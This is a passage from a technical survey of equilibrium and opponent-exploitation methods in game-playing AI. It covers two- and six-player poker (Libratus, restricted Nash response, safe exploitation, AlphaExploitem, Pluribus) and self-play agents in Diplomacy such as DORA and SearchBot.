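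These methods were a key part of Libratus, which in January 2017 became the first program to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em. It won by an average of 147 mbb a hand over 120,000 hands against four players, without modeling each player to exploit them. This win is the strongest practical evidence for equilibrium as a goal, since the professionals had 20 days to look for weaknesses and shared a large prize according to how well they did. The match didn't measure Libratus's exploitability, however, and four skilled people searching for three weeks are a much weaker test than a program that can read the policy.

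Researchers who work on Stratego face the same problem. DeepNash, which Leal credits with master-level play, uses regularised self-play to look for an equilibrium. Stratego is too large for anyone to check how close DeepNash came, so its developers relied on results such as an 84% win rate against expert humans on an online platform. The case for Ataraxos, a stronger program from 2025, is also based on wins against strong opponents. Given Lisý and Bowling's results, such records should count as evidence of skill against those opponents, but only as weak evidence of low exploitability.

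### Restricted Nash response

CFR5 won only 4% as much from A60 as a tailored counter-strategy did. A designer who has seen A60 play will want to win more, but a best response to a model of A60 can fail badly if the model is wrong.

Johanson and colleagues tested how counter-strategies built to beat one poker program perform against others. They watched each of seven programs play, typically for five million hands, and recorded how often it took each action in each situation of an abstract game. They then computed a best response to each record. These counter-strategies did very well against their intended targets but usually lost to the other programs. Six of the seven lost to A60, the weakest program in the group, and only the one designed for it won.

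The same paper introduced restricted Nash response, a compromise between a best response and an equilibrium policy. It works as follows:

1. Build a model $m$ of the opponent from past play.
2. Choose a probability $p$ that he will follow the model.
3. Set up a modified game in which a hidden coin toss begins each hand. With probability $p$ the opponent has to follow $m$, and with probability $1-p$ he can play however he likes. The agent can't see the result of the toss.
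4. Find an equilibrium of this modified game. The agent's side of it is the restricted Nash response.

In symbols, the agent solves

$$\max_x \Big[\, p\,u(x,m) + (1-p)\min_y u(x,y) \,\Big].$$

With $p = 0$ this gives an ordinary equilibrium policy, and with $p = 1$ a best response to the model $m$. For values in between, it gives a policy that earns at least as much against $m$ as any other policy that is no more exploitable. If another such policy earned more against $m$, it would do better on the first term and at least as well on the second, so the agent's policy would not be the maximum.

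The model can be the rock-paper-scissors player from the earlier examples, who shows rock half the time and each of the other signs a quarter of the time. Even when $p$ is above zero, the free part of the opponent's play can hide this bias, so the agent may have no reason to favour paper. With $p = 0.5$, the model contributes 0.25 to the total probability of rock, and the free part can add the 1/12 needed to reach 1/3 by showing rock one time in six. If the free part also shows paper and scissors 5/12 of the time each, the opponent's overall play is uniform and the agent has nothing to exploit.

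This remains possible until $p$ reaches 2/3, when the model alone accounts for rock in one third of all games and the free part has to split its play between paper and scissors. For any higher $p$, rock appears more than one third of the time whatever the free part does, and the agent switches to playing paper two thirds of the time and rock one third, the mixture that became profitable at the same threshold in the earlier calculation. A designer who sets $p$ at 0.6 therefore gets the equilibrium policy, and the model has no effect on how the agent plays.

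Poker rewards a small departure from equilibrium much more generously. Johanson and colleagues tried many values of $p$ and found that a slight loss of profit against the model could buy a very large fall in exploitability. For the main comparison, they set $p$ separately for each opponent so that exploitability in the abstract game was about 100 mbb a hand. The table compares the winnings of CFR5 with those of the two counter-strategies tailored to each opponent, all in mbb a hand:

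| Opponent | CFR5 | Restricted Nash response | Approximate best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 85 | 137 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 234 | 330 |
| A60 | 93 | 582 | 2,170 |
| A80 | 41 | 293 | 1,048 |
| S1239 | 70 | 111 | 106 |
| S1399 | 68 | 112 | 118 |
| S2298 | 17 | 31 | 33 |

Each restricted response won at least 1.6 times as much from its target as CFR5 did. Against the other six programs and CFR5, each restricted response won an average of between 7 and 57 mbb a hand, while each best response lost an average of between 2 and 472. But CFR5 won more than every restricted response against the same opponents. It won slightly more than the three designed for the S programs and far more than the one designed for A60, which averaged 7 where CFR5 averaged 51. A restricted response therefore wins much more than an equilibrium policy when its model of the opponent is right, but less, sometimes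 far less, when the model is wrong.

An agent also has to decide which model fits its opponent. Johanson and colleagues let a learning algorithm choose among four restricted responses during matches of 1,000 hands. Against two competition programs that none of the four had been designed for, this agent won more than CFR5 did. The same algorithm did poorly when it chose among four best responses.

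However, the models required a great deal of data. Johanson and colleagues got reasonable results from one million hands of the opponent's play, far more than a human is likely to provide. In 2019, Brown and Sandholm chose not to try to exploit opponents, partly because the methods of the time needed too many hands to match human ability outside small games. A player who had revealed a weakness could also stop at any moment.

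### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted Nash response risks earning less than the value of the game. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) instead defines safe exploitation as trying to profit from the opponent's mistakes while earning at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does.

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, showed that an agent can do this by keeping an account of the opponent's gifts. A gift is what he loses by choosing an action that does worse than the value of the game allows. The agent starts with a budget $k_1 = 0$. In round $t$, it may use any policy $x_t$ whose exploitability is at most $k_t$. If the opponent chooses action $b_t$, the new budget is

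$$k_{t+1} = k_t + u(x_t,b_t) - V.$$

The agent risks only what the opponent has already given it. No action by the opponent can push the agent more than $k_t$ below $V$, so the budget never becomes negative. After $T$ rounds, the agent's total expected payoff is $TV + k_{T+1}$, which is at least $TV$.

The account has to use expected payoffs rather than actual winnings, because a player can win by luck. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player plays uniformly at random in the first round and, if she wins, always shows paper in the second. She wins the first round a third of the time without any mistake by her opponent. If he knows her plan, he then shows scissors and wins a point. She loses a third of a point on average over the two rounds, so her policy isn't safe.

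In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the budget never grows, because no sign loses on average to the uniform policy. If there were a fourth sign that lost to the other three, an opponent who played it would give the agent one point to risk. The agent could then play paper for one round and still be sure of breaking even on average.

The same limit applies to the nit and the maniac in Kuhn poker. Neither gives an equilibrium player any extra profit, so an agent that insists on complete safety can never start to exploit them. A player who calls with a jack, however, adds to the agent's budget. Hidden cards make the budget harder to track, because a hand that ends with a fold may not reveal whether the opponent made a mistake, and to remain safe the agent has to assume that he didn't.

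An agent that can accept a small loss has more room to exploit weak opponents. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) considers a player whose regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, in a symmetric game with value zero. She may lose an amount of order $\sqrt{T}$, but can win an amount proportional to $T$ from an opponent who keeps playing badly. Leaving constants aside, she risks about 100 points over 10,000 rounds for the chance of winning thousands. An equilibrium policy avoids this risk, so the better choice depends on how much she minds the possible loss.

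Ganzfried and Sandholm's guarantee also assumes that the agent starts from an exact equilibrium. Jeary and Turrini note that safe exploitation had therefore worked only in small games, and they extend it to approximate equilibria. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, argue that the traditional safety requirement is too strict for large games, where any program is already somewhat exploitable. They propose "adaptation safety", which requires only that trying to exploit an opponent not make the program more exploitable than it was before. This is a sensible limit on the added risk, but the protection it offers depends on how exploitable the program already was. Slumbot, for example, could have met the standard while still losing four big blinds a hand to a best response.

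### AlphaExploitem

AlphaExploitem, which Murgoci and colleagues presented in May 2026, learns to exploit opponents instead of following an explicit rule about risk. It builds on AlphaHoldem, a self-play program for no-limit hold'em that treats every hand separately, by adding a record of all earlier hands against the same opponent. One neural network summarizes each past hand, and another combines the summaries into a description of the session, which the agent uses alongside its own cards and the betting in the current hand.

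It trains against three kinds of opponent. A league of its strongest earlier versions pushes it towards sound play. Hand-written weak players, such as the nit and the maniac, have habits it can learn to recognise. Other earlier versions, which can also remember past hands, add more variety.

Murgoci and colleagues tested the agent on Kuhn and Leduc poker, against both the weak players from its training and others it had never played. The table gives average winnings per hand. The last column averages the best-response values they list for each opponent.

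| Opponents | Equilibrium policy | AlphaExploitem without its record of past hands | AlphaExploitem | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, from training | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Leduc, from training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

The agent won at least twice as much as the equilibrium policy in every row. Without its record of past hands, it won at most half as much as it did with the record, so most of the advantage came from recognising the opponent. The full agent also kept much of its advantage against new opponents, although the same researchers wrote these and based many of them on similar styles. The paper gives the equilibrium policy's winnings in chips and the agent's in big blinds, but plots them on the same scale.

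The Kuhn figures match an equilibrium with $c = 0.1$, although the paper gives $c = 1/3$. With $c = 1/3$, the equilibrium policy would have won about 0.095 chips a hand from the training opponents instead of 0.079. This is still only a quarter of what AlphaExploitem won.

Murgoci and colleagues also claim that the agent loses nothing against an equilibrium player. In Leduc poker, its average result against one approached zero as training went on but never reached it. Playing against an equilibrium player is a reasonable check on basic competence, but a poor test of safety. The nit and the maniac also break even against an equilibrium player, and both lose a quarter of a chip a hand to a best response. An equilibrium player doesn't look for weaknesses, so an agent can break even against one and still be highly exploitable.

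The paper reports no test against an opponent that learns to exploit AlphaExploitem. The weak players in the evaluation never adapt. One switches between the maniac's style and constant folding, but it does so every 50 hands regardless of how the agent plays. The earlier versions of itself that the agent played in training could react to its play, and this may have taught it some caution, but Murgoci and colleagues did not measure how much.

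A player could deceive an agent that relies on its memory of an opponent. He could fold constantly for the first half of a session, wait for the agent to start bluffing on every hand, and then call. The early folding would lose him chips, so whether the trick is profitable depends on how far the agent overreacts and how quickly it recovers. Training an exploiter against a frozen copy of AlphaExploitem, over whole sessions rather than single hands, would give a lower bound on what he could win.

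## Six-player poker: what a Nash equilibrium does not guarantee

In 2019, Pluribus became the first program to beat leading professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. Brown and Sandholm trained it by self-play with a variant of CFR, the method behind most strong two-player programs. With six players, though, the guarantees that make an equilibrium policy attractive no longer hold. Every finite game still has an equilibrium, but a player who follows one may lose on average.

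Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed "to create an AI that empirically consistently defeats human opponents", including elite professionals, rather than to reach an equilibrium. This is an average-case objective against strong human players.

### Opponents who change together

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy is safe for a player because her opponent can't gain by changing his policy, and she can lose only what he gains. With more players, an opponent's change can hurt her even if he gains nothing, because a third player may collect what she loses. Several opponents can also change their policies at once, but the definition of equilibrium considers only one player changing at a time.

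MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, illustrate the problem with a three-player game called Offense-Defense. Players 1 and 2 each attack either the other or player 0, who can relax or defend. Attacking player 0 wins a point from her if she relaxes and nothing if she defends. If one of them attacks player 0 while the other attacks him, he loses a point to his attacker. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, the attacks cancel out.

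Suppose that players 1 and 2 attack each other and player 0 relaxes. Everyone gets zero, and this is an equilibrium. If player 1 turned on player 0, he would win a point from her but lose one to player 2. Player 0 would gain nothing by defending. But if players 1 and 2 both turn on her, each wins a point and she loses two, whereas defending would have guaranteed her zero. There is also an equilibrium in which she defends, but the definition of equilibrium gives no reason to choose it over the one in which she relaxes.

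The payoffs in Offense-Defense always add up to zero, so the zero-sum condition does not protect players once there are three of them. Any two-player general-sum game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a third player who makes no decisions and whose payoff is the negative of the other two's total. Adding such a player to the Battle of the Sexes would make it zero-sum, but the couple could still spend the evening apart.

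### The Lemonade Stand Game

Interchangeability fails as well. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Suppose the ring has 12 places, numbered 0 to 11, and each of three players earns the distance to the nearest other player. If nobody randomises, the players are in equilibrium only when they stand four places apart, which they can do in four ways: 0, 4, 8; 1, 5, 9; 2, 6, 10; and 3, 7, 11. Everybody earns 4 in each.

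Suppose the players work out their equilibria separately. One takes place 0 from the first set, another takes 5 from the second, and the third takes 10 from the third. The players at 0 and 10 are two places apart and earn 2 each, while the player at 5 earns 5. The player at 10 could earn 3 by moving to 8 or 9, so the three are not in equilibrium, even though each followed an equilibrium. If each player picked an equilibrium at random and took a place from it, they would end up evenly spaced only one time in 72.

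*The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) reports on two tournaments that used a different scoring rule. A player scored the sum of the distances to the nearest player on each side. Under this rule, players at places 0, 5 and 10 score 7, 10 and 7, and nobody can gain by moving. Other combinations of places drawn from different equilibria are still not equilibria. If the players take 0, 1 and 2 from the same three sets, the middle player scores 2 and could score 10 by moving to the far side of the ring.

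Nine teams entered programs in each of the 2009 and 2010 tournaments, and the game lasted 100 rounds. In an earlier trial, a program that never moved beat a variety of sophisticated ones. A player who stays put is easy to cooperate with, because another player can stand opposite. Two players in opposite places share 18 of the 24 points in a round, and the third gets 6 wherever they stand. Two players stood opposite each other in 67.6% of rounds in 2009 and 96.7% in 2010, compared with 22.9% for random play. According to Zinkevich and colleagues, the rankings depended on how much a program cooperated and how much it earned while cooperating. The hard part was getting another program to settle on the same equilibrium, which an entrant could not do by calculation alone.

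### Finding an equilibrium

Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for finding an equilibrium in general games with three or more players. The problem is PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a class of problems that always have a solution but that researchers doubt can be solved efficiently. Finding an equilibrium is already PPAD-hard in two-player general-sum games. Three-player zero-sum games can't be easier, because any two-player general-sum game becomes one when a third player is added who makes no choices and whose payoff brings the total to zero.

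Exact solutions are therefore available only for very small games. A common test is three-player Kuhn poker, which adds an ace to the jack, queen and king of the two-player game. According to *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026), it has 48 information states and a game tree of 601 nodes. Ganzfried (2025), in *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, solved it in under 2.5 seconds after removing obviously bad actions, such as folding an ace to a bet. Only one method in Gambit, a standard software package for game theory, could solve it, and that method took over 40 seconds and gave a less exact answer.

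CFR can run on much larger games, but the proof that it converges to equilibrium no longer holds with three or more players. In a three-player zero-sum game, the players' average payoffs still cancel when their regrets are added together. But each player's regret depends on what the other two did together in each round, and their separate average policies don't record this. For example, two opponents who each bluff half the time might always bluff in the same rounds or never in the same rounds. Their average policies are the same in both cases, but the best reply may differ.

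If every player's regret goes to zero, what the record of play approaches is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Imagine a mediator who draws a combination of policies, one per player, from a distribution that everybody knows, and tells each player which policy to use. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player could do better on average by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator and always use one fixed policy. In symbols, a distribution $\mu$ over combinations $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ has to satisfy

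$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[u_i(x_i', x_{-i})\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[u_i(x)\big]$$

for every player $i$ and every fixed policy $x_i'$, where $x_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everybody else. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' draws are independent. In self-play there is no mediator, but players who learn from a shared history can end up coordinating as if there were one.

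The coordination disappears when the agents leave training. Suppose the couple in the Battle of the Sexes get 3 points each for an evening together at their own favourite event, 2 for one at the other's favourite, and nothing if they are apart. If they alternate together between football and ballet, each averages 2.5 points. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium, because either would average at most 1.5 by always going to the same event while the other kept alternating. If we then pair agents from two such training runs, each follows only its own average policy, choosing each event at random half the time. They meet on half of their evenings and average 1.25 points. Either could average 1.5 by always choosing its favourite, so the average policies don't form an equilibrium, even though the play that produced them was stable.

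CFR does have another guarantee in games of any size. It learns to avoid actions that are worse than some alternative no matter what the other players do, and then actions that become worse in the same way once those are eliminated. This rules out many actions in Kuhn poker, but Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018) note in *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* that it rules out only a very small fraction of actions in full hold'em.

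Nobody can check how close CFR comes to equilibrium in six-player hold'em, but in the small poker games where researchers can check, it comes close anyway. Ganzfried cites a result in three-player Kuhn poker in which no player could gain more than 0.0045 chips by deviating. In three-player Leduc poker, MacQueen and Wright found gains of at most 0.017 with CFR and 0.013 with CFR+. They were rerunning a test from a 2010 study, which had found possible gains of 0.130 and made the game look like a counterexample for years.

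### What exploitability measures here

With more than two players, researchers usually measure exploitability by how much each player could gain by deviating alone:

$$\text{gain}_i(x) = \max_{x_i'} u_i(x_i', x_{-i}) - u_i(x).$$

They then add up or average the gains. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the result measures both stability and safety, but with more players it measures only stability. In the Offense-Defense equilibrium above, every player's gain from deviating is zero, yet player 0 can lose two points. If a six-player poker policy had low exploitability in this sense, a player could gain little by departing from it while the other five kept to it, but one copy of the policy could still lose heavily against five opponents playing other strategies.

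A designer who wants such a limit could treat all the other players as a single opponent whose only aim is to harm the agent. The game then has two sides with opposed interests, so the agent can again secure a minimum payoff. MacQueen (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play via Polymatrix Decomposability*, mentions "paranoid" agents that learn this way and says their policies are robust but probably not the best available.

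The Lemonade Stand Game shows how much a player can lose by playing for the best guarantee. Under the nearest-player rule, choosing a place at random guarantees an average of 1.5. No policy guarantees more, because the other two players could take a random pair of opposite places. But if they are standing at 4 and 8, a player earns 4 by standing at 0 and averages only 1.67 by choosing at random. Choosing at random then gives up more than half of the available payoff to guard against collusion that isn't happening.

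Each poker player tries to win money for themselves, and the rules forbid players to share information about their cards. An agent that assumed its five opponents had pooled their cards would fold many hands that make money against independent players. The assumption is more reasonable where opponents profit from working together. In the lemonade tournaments, two programs regularly held a third to 6 points, less than an equal share of 8, but they did this to raise their own scores and seldom pushed the third program lower. Two players can do so by crowding in on both sides of a third, yet somebody scored below 6 in only 14.8% of rounds in 2009 and 1.6% in 2010, compared with 41.7% for random play.

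### How Pluribus plays

Pluribus first computes a rough policy for the whole game, which Brown and Sandholm call the blueprint. It starts by playing at random in all six seats, then learns by CFR, updating one player's regrets after each simulated hand. For part of the training it gives later rounds more weight, so that the random play at the start soon stops mattering. Like the older two-player programs, it groups similar hands and limits the number of bet sizes it considers, to between 1 and 14 at each decision. Computing the blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent.

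During a match, Pluribus follows the blueprint in the first of the four betting rounds, unless an opponent makes a bet of an unusual size. In later rounds, it searches for a better policy for the situation it is in. Libratus, its two-player predecessor, searched only when it could look all the way to the end of the hand. Looking that far takes too much computation with six players, so Pluribus stops partway and estimates what the remaining play is worth.

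A chess program can give each position at the edge of its search a fixed value, but in poker this can be badly misleading, as Brown and Sandholm show with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose player 1 chooses a sign in secret and player 2 then chooses his. If player 1 looks one move ahead and assumes player 2 will play each sign with equal probability, every sign seems worth zero. Always showing rock then looks as good as any other strategy, though player 2 could switch to paper and win every round.

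Pluribus deals with this by letting each player choose among four ways to continue when the search reaches its limit. One is the blueprint, and the other three are versions of it that fold more, call more or raise more. A lopsided policy would do badly against at least one of these, so the search tends to find a balanced one. Before acting, Pluribus also works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, because opponents will fold to a player who bets only with strong hands.

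Pluribus's search uses a very limited form of worst-case reasoning. It considers three alternatives to the blueprint and assumes that each opponent will choose whatever earns that opponent the most. It doesn't prepare for opponents who form a coalition. Pluribus also doesn't try to learn its opponents' habits, so its policy is the same whoever it plays.

### The matches against professionals

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats. In one, a single copy played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. The players used fixed aliases, so they could study how each opponent played, and they shared $50,000 according to their results. In the other, one professional played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played this format in the original experiment.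 Facebook AI (2019), which had helped develop the program, later added a match with Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best player in the world at this form of poker.

All the results are corrected for luck, which means they required about a tenth as many hands as they otherwise would have. The margins below are in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand.

| Match | Hands | Margin for Pluribus | Standard error |
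|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus, five professionals | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| Five copies, Elias | 5,000 | 40 | 22 |
| Five copies, Ferguson | 5,000 | 25 | 20 |
| Five copies, Loeliger | 5,000 | 5 | 10 |

A margin of 48 is very high for professional poker, but the uncertainty is large, with a conventional 95% interval of about −1 to 97. Brown and Sandholm tested only whether Pluribus was profitable, and they calculate that a program that only breaks even in the long run would do at least this well 2.8% of the time. Facebook AI puts the figure at 2.1%. Elias and Ferguson together lost by 32, with a standard error of 15, which is similarly strong evidence. Loeliger's result is consistent with him being as good as Pluribus or slightly better.

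A human who plays against five copies is looking for a profitable way to depart from a policy that everyone else follows, which is what exploitability measures in a game like this. None of the three humans found one. A copy that plays against five humans faces opponents unlike those it trained with, and even an exact equilibrium policy would have no guarantee against losing to them. The copy's success in the first match in the table is therefore more surprising.

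As with Libratus, wins over professionals don't show that Pluribus has low exploitability. The players could not inspect its policy, and each of the three who faced five copies had only 5,000 hands to find a weakness. Their failure to beat Pluribus is good evidence that a strong human would struggle to do so, which was what Brown and Sandholm wanted to know.

### An equilibrium player in a three-player game

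Pluribus beat human players without any proof that its policy was close to an equilibrium. Ganzfried and colleagues tested a policy known to be part of an equilibrium in three-player Kuhn poker. The game has infinitely many equilibria, and how much an equilibrium policy earns depends on which equilibrium the other players follow. So they chose a policy with the best worst-case payoff, assuming the others would follow some equilibrium from the same known family.

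Its opponents were ten programs that students had written for a class. Some followed hand-written rules, and others used neural networks, CFR or opponent models. Every group of three played matches of 3,000 hands in all six seating orders, with the same cards each time, and repeated this ten times. The equilibrium player won the most, 281,000 chips, or about 0.035 a hand. The best student program won 254,000, or about 0.031 a hand.

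The result shows that an equilibrium policy can do well without a guarantee, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. One program lost 956,000 chips, more than half of the losing programs' total, so the contest was in large part about who could profit most from one very bad player. The published totals also add up to a loss of 177,000 chips when they should sum to zero, and this discrepancy is several times as large as the equilibrium player's lead. Ganzfried and colleagues say that more extensive experiments are needed to show whether the conclusion holds in other games.

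Later work by the same lead author suggests that an agent can do better than equilibrium. In *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick (2022) describe an agent that plays an equilibrium policy for a set number of hands while observing its opponents. It keeps a separate model of each opponent in each seat. The models start centred on an equilibrium, and the agent updates them with Bayes' rule as it sees how its opponents bet and which cards they turn over. It then switches to a best response to the models. In three-player Kuhn poker, it won significantly more than all its opponents, which included several exact equilibrium players.

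A best response can go badly wrong if an opponent changes style, whether the game has two players or three. In two-player poker, an agent that departs from equilibrium also gives up a guarantee that holds against every opponent. Equilibrium play offers no such guarantee in a three-player game, so the case for it rests on how well it does in practice.

### Games that nearly split into pairs

MacQueen and Wright suggest why self-play might work in some multiplayer games. A multiplayer game can consist of separate two-player zero-sum games, one for each pair of players, where each player uses a single policy against everybody and adds up the results. In such a game, players in a coarse correlated equilibrium lose nothing when they stop coordinating, because their average policies form a Nash equilibrium.

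That condition alone doesn't make the policies safe. Offense-Defense splits into pairs in this way, and player 0 can still lose two points. Players 1 and 2 could each do better in their own game against player 0, and they refrain only because of what they would lose to each other. MacQueen and Wright therefore add a second condition, subgame stability, which requires that in any equilibrium of the whole game, no player can gain more than a small amount $\gamma$ in any of the pairwise games.

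An opponent's gain in a pairwise game is the agent's loss, so no opponent can then cost the agent more than $\gamma$. With $n$ players, the others can cost it at most $(n-1)\gamma$ between them, even if they plan it together. Most games don't split exactly. If each player's payoffs are always within $\delta$ of those in a game that does, the approximation can add an error of $\delta$ to what the agent earned in training and another $\delta$ to what it earns against new opponents. Under slightly stricter conditions on $\gamma$, the bound becomes

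$$\text{loss against new opponents} \;\le\; (n-1)\gamma + 2\delta.$$

In Offense-Defense, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0, so the bound is 2, which is exactly what player 0 can lose.

The conditions may hold for sensible play even if they fail for the game as a whole. In Bad Card, another of MacQueen and Wright's examples, three players contest a pot and one of them has a losing card. That player's payoff from calling depends on whether both of the others fold, which no set of pairwise games can reproduce. But folding a good card is always a mistake, and if players never do it, the game splits perfectly into pairwise games. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that good players of multiplayer hold'em, whether human or trained by self-play, similarly keep to a part of the game that nearly splits into stable pairwise games.

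They could not check this in hold'em, so they used three-player Leduc poker. They trained CFR+ 30 times from different random starting points and looked for the set of pairwise games that best matched the resulting policies. They repeated the whole procedure 30 times. On average, $\delta$ was 0.009 and $\gamma$ was 0.004, giving a bound of about 0.026. When they mixed policies from different runs, the bound was on average 2.5 times higher than the actual losses. MacQueen found an even closer match in three-player Kuhn poker.

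For contrast, MacQueen and Wright tried a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game where players rely on one another's hints. Policies from separate training runs did badly together, and both $\delta$ and $\gamma$ were much higher. The measure therefore distinguishes a game where policies learned in self-play work with new partners from one where they don't.

This explanation of Pluribus's success is promising but incomplete. All the opponents in the Leduc test had learned by CFR+, and their policies were fairly similar. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), MacQueen found that the largest difference within a set of 30 policies was only 0.26. The set with the most varied policies also had the largest losses. Some of the safety in the test may therefore have come from the opponents' similarity, and the professionals Pluribus faced had not learned by CFR+. The test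 would need to be repeated with policies fitted to human play to find out whether good human players stay within the same part of the game.

The bound also limits only how much worse a policy can do than in training. Six copies of Pluribus break even on average, so a small bound would mean Pluribus could not lose much to the professionals. The bound would not explain a win of 48 mbb a hand, which had to come from the professionals' mistakes.

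## Diplomacy: an equilibrium that human players do not share

In six-player poker, Pluribus beat professionals with a policy learned without human data. The same approach has not worked in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory but can seldom take any without one another's support. Players have to judge which moves others will back, and an agent trained only with copies of itself learns habits that human players don't share.

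In Diplomacy, each player controls a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and the same number of units, and wins by reaching 18 centres. On each turn, all players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, carry an army across water, or support another unit, including a rival's. An attack on an occupied province fails unless another unit supports the attack.

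Most of the research uses the "no-press" version, in which players can't send messages and can signal only through their orders. If the game ends in a draw, researchers usually give player $i$, who holds $C_i$ centres, a score of

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}.$$

If one player has 10 centres and the three surviving rivals have 8 each, the leader scores 34% and each rival scores 22%. Seven equally good players each average one seventh, or 14.3%. The scores always add up to 100%, so one player's gain is a loss to the rest as a group, but any two players can still gain together at the expense of a third.

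### DORA against two opponents: humans and itself

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. A player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders on a turn, so DORA can't compare them all. One neural network proposes a short list of combinations for each player, and another estimates the score each player can expect from the resulting positions. DORA then approximates an equilibrium of the current turn with regret matching, the rule that CFR uses to choose actions. It plays its part of that equilibrium and trains both networks on the result. DORA also looks for combinations missing from the list by changing a few orders in one area of the map, and keeps a new combination if it does better against the current equilibrium.

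This worked very well in a two-player version, France against Austria, with the same map and rules. Top human players could practise against DORA as often as they liked before the official games. Over 26 games, DORA averaged 78% after a correction for luck.

Although DORA was better than top humans, it was still far from an equilibrium policy, which would hold any opponent to 50% over the two sides. Bakhtin and colleagues trained an exploiter that started from DORA's networks and continued training against a fixed copy of DORA. The exploiter won 90.5% of its games, and 85.8% when DORA also searched for new combinations during play.

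Pure self-play has continued to succeed in two-player games. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that learned an online strategy game without human data and held the top of the public one-against-one ladder over two months. Its developers deferred the team and multiplayer versions to future work.

In seven-player Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues tested agents by playing one agent against six copies of another. SearchBot, an earlier agent, relies on a network that imitates human players. The "human-start agent" in the table learned by self-play, but it began with networks trained on human games and kept drawing its candidate orders from a network trained only on human games. If all seven players were equally strong, each would be expected to score 14.3%.

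| A and B | One A among six B | One B among six A |
|---|---|---|
| Human-start agent and SearchBot | 36.3% | 0.5% |
| DORA and SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| DORA and human-start agent | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| DORA and a second DORA | 7.5% | 3.2% |

When two agents differ mainly in strength, the stronger one should do well alone against six copies of the weaker one, and the weaker one should do badly when the roles are reversed. The human-start agent and SearchBot fit this pattern, but DORA and SearchBot do not. If SearchBot scored 1.1% against six DORAs only because it was much weaker, DORA should have scored well above average against six SearchBots, but it scored slightly below average. If DORA were simply weak, a lone SearchBot should have beaten six DORAs.

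The two DORAs are the clearest case, because they came from the same training method with different random seeds. Each does badly among copies of the other, so neither can be much stronger. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that separate runs probably reach different equilibria, each of which works only among players who share it.

Support orders show how this can happen. Suppose two neighbours want to take a province from a third player. One must attack while the other supports. A support order has to name the exact move it supports, so if both attack or both support, they gain nothing. A population will coordinate perfectly if the western neighbour always attacks, or if the eastern one always does. A player who moves from one population to the other will fail in every joint attack, while the other six succeed with one another. As in the Lemonade Stand Game, a player can follow an equilibrium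 and still do badly because the others follow a different one.

This explanation fits the scores, but nobody has checked how close DORA is to an equilibrium of the seven-player game. The starting point clearly matters, because an agent that began with human data did far better than DORA among human-like players, even though it also improved through self-play.

### SearchBot and players who adapt

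*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced SearchBot a year before DORA. SearchBot relies on a blueprint, a network trained to imitate above-average players from 46,148 online games. On each turn, it takes each player's most likely orders according to the blueprint and approximates an equilibrium among them, assuming that everyone will follow the blueprint afterwards. The equilibrium therefore covers only one turn at a time, and only orders that humans might plausibly give.

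SearchBot played 116 anonymous games on a popular Diplomacy website and averaged 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points. It ranked 17th of 901 players. This is a direct measure of average-case performance, and Gray and colleagues call performance among humans the most important one. They measured exploitability as well, because the population might change in response to the agent. Their argument has three steps:

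1. If an agent is very strong, other players may start to copy its style.
2. As that style becomes more common, it becomes worthwhile to learn how to beat it.
3. An agent with a highly exploitable style may then do badly, even though it did well against the original population.

The first step has happened in other games. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, a developer of the Go program AlphaGo Zero, on the corner openings the program discovered through self-play. Human players studied these openings, and Silver says they are now the norm in top-level competition.

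In the average-case objective, the distribution $D$ of opponents depends on which agent the designer releases. A policy that is best against today's players may not be best once they have adapted to it. This matters more when the agent fills many seats and people can recognise and study it. SearchBot played under several accounts among hundreds of people, so they had little chance to adapt to it. People would have more chance to adapt to a program that thousands of them played every day.

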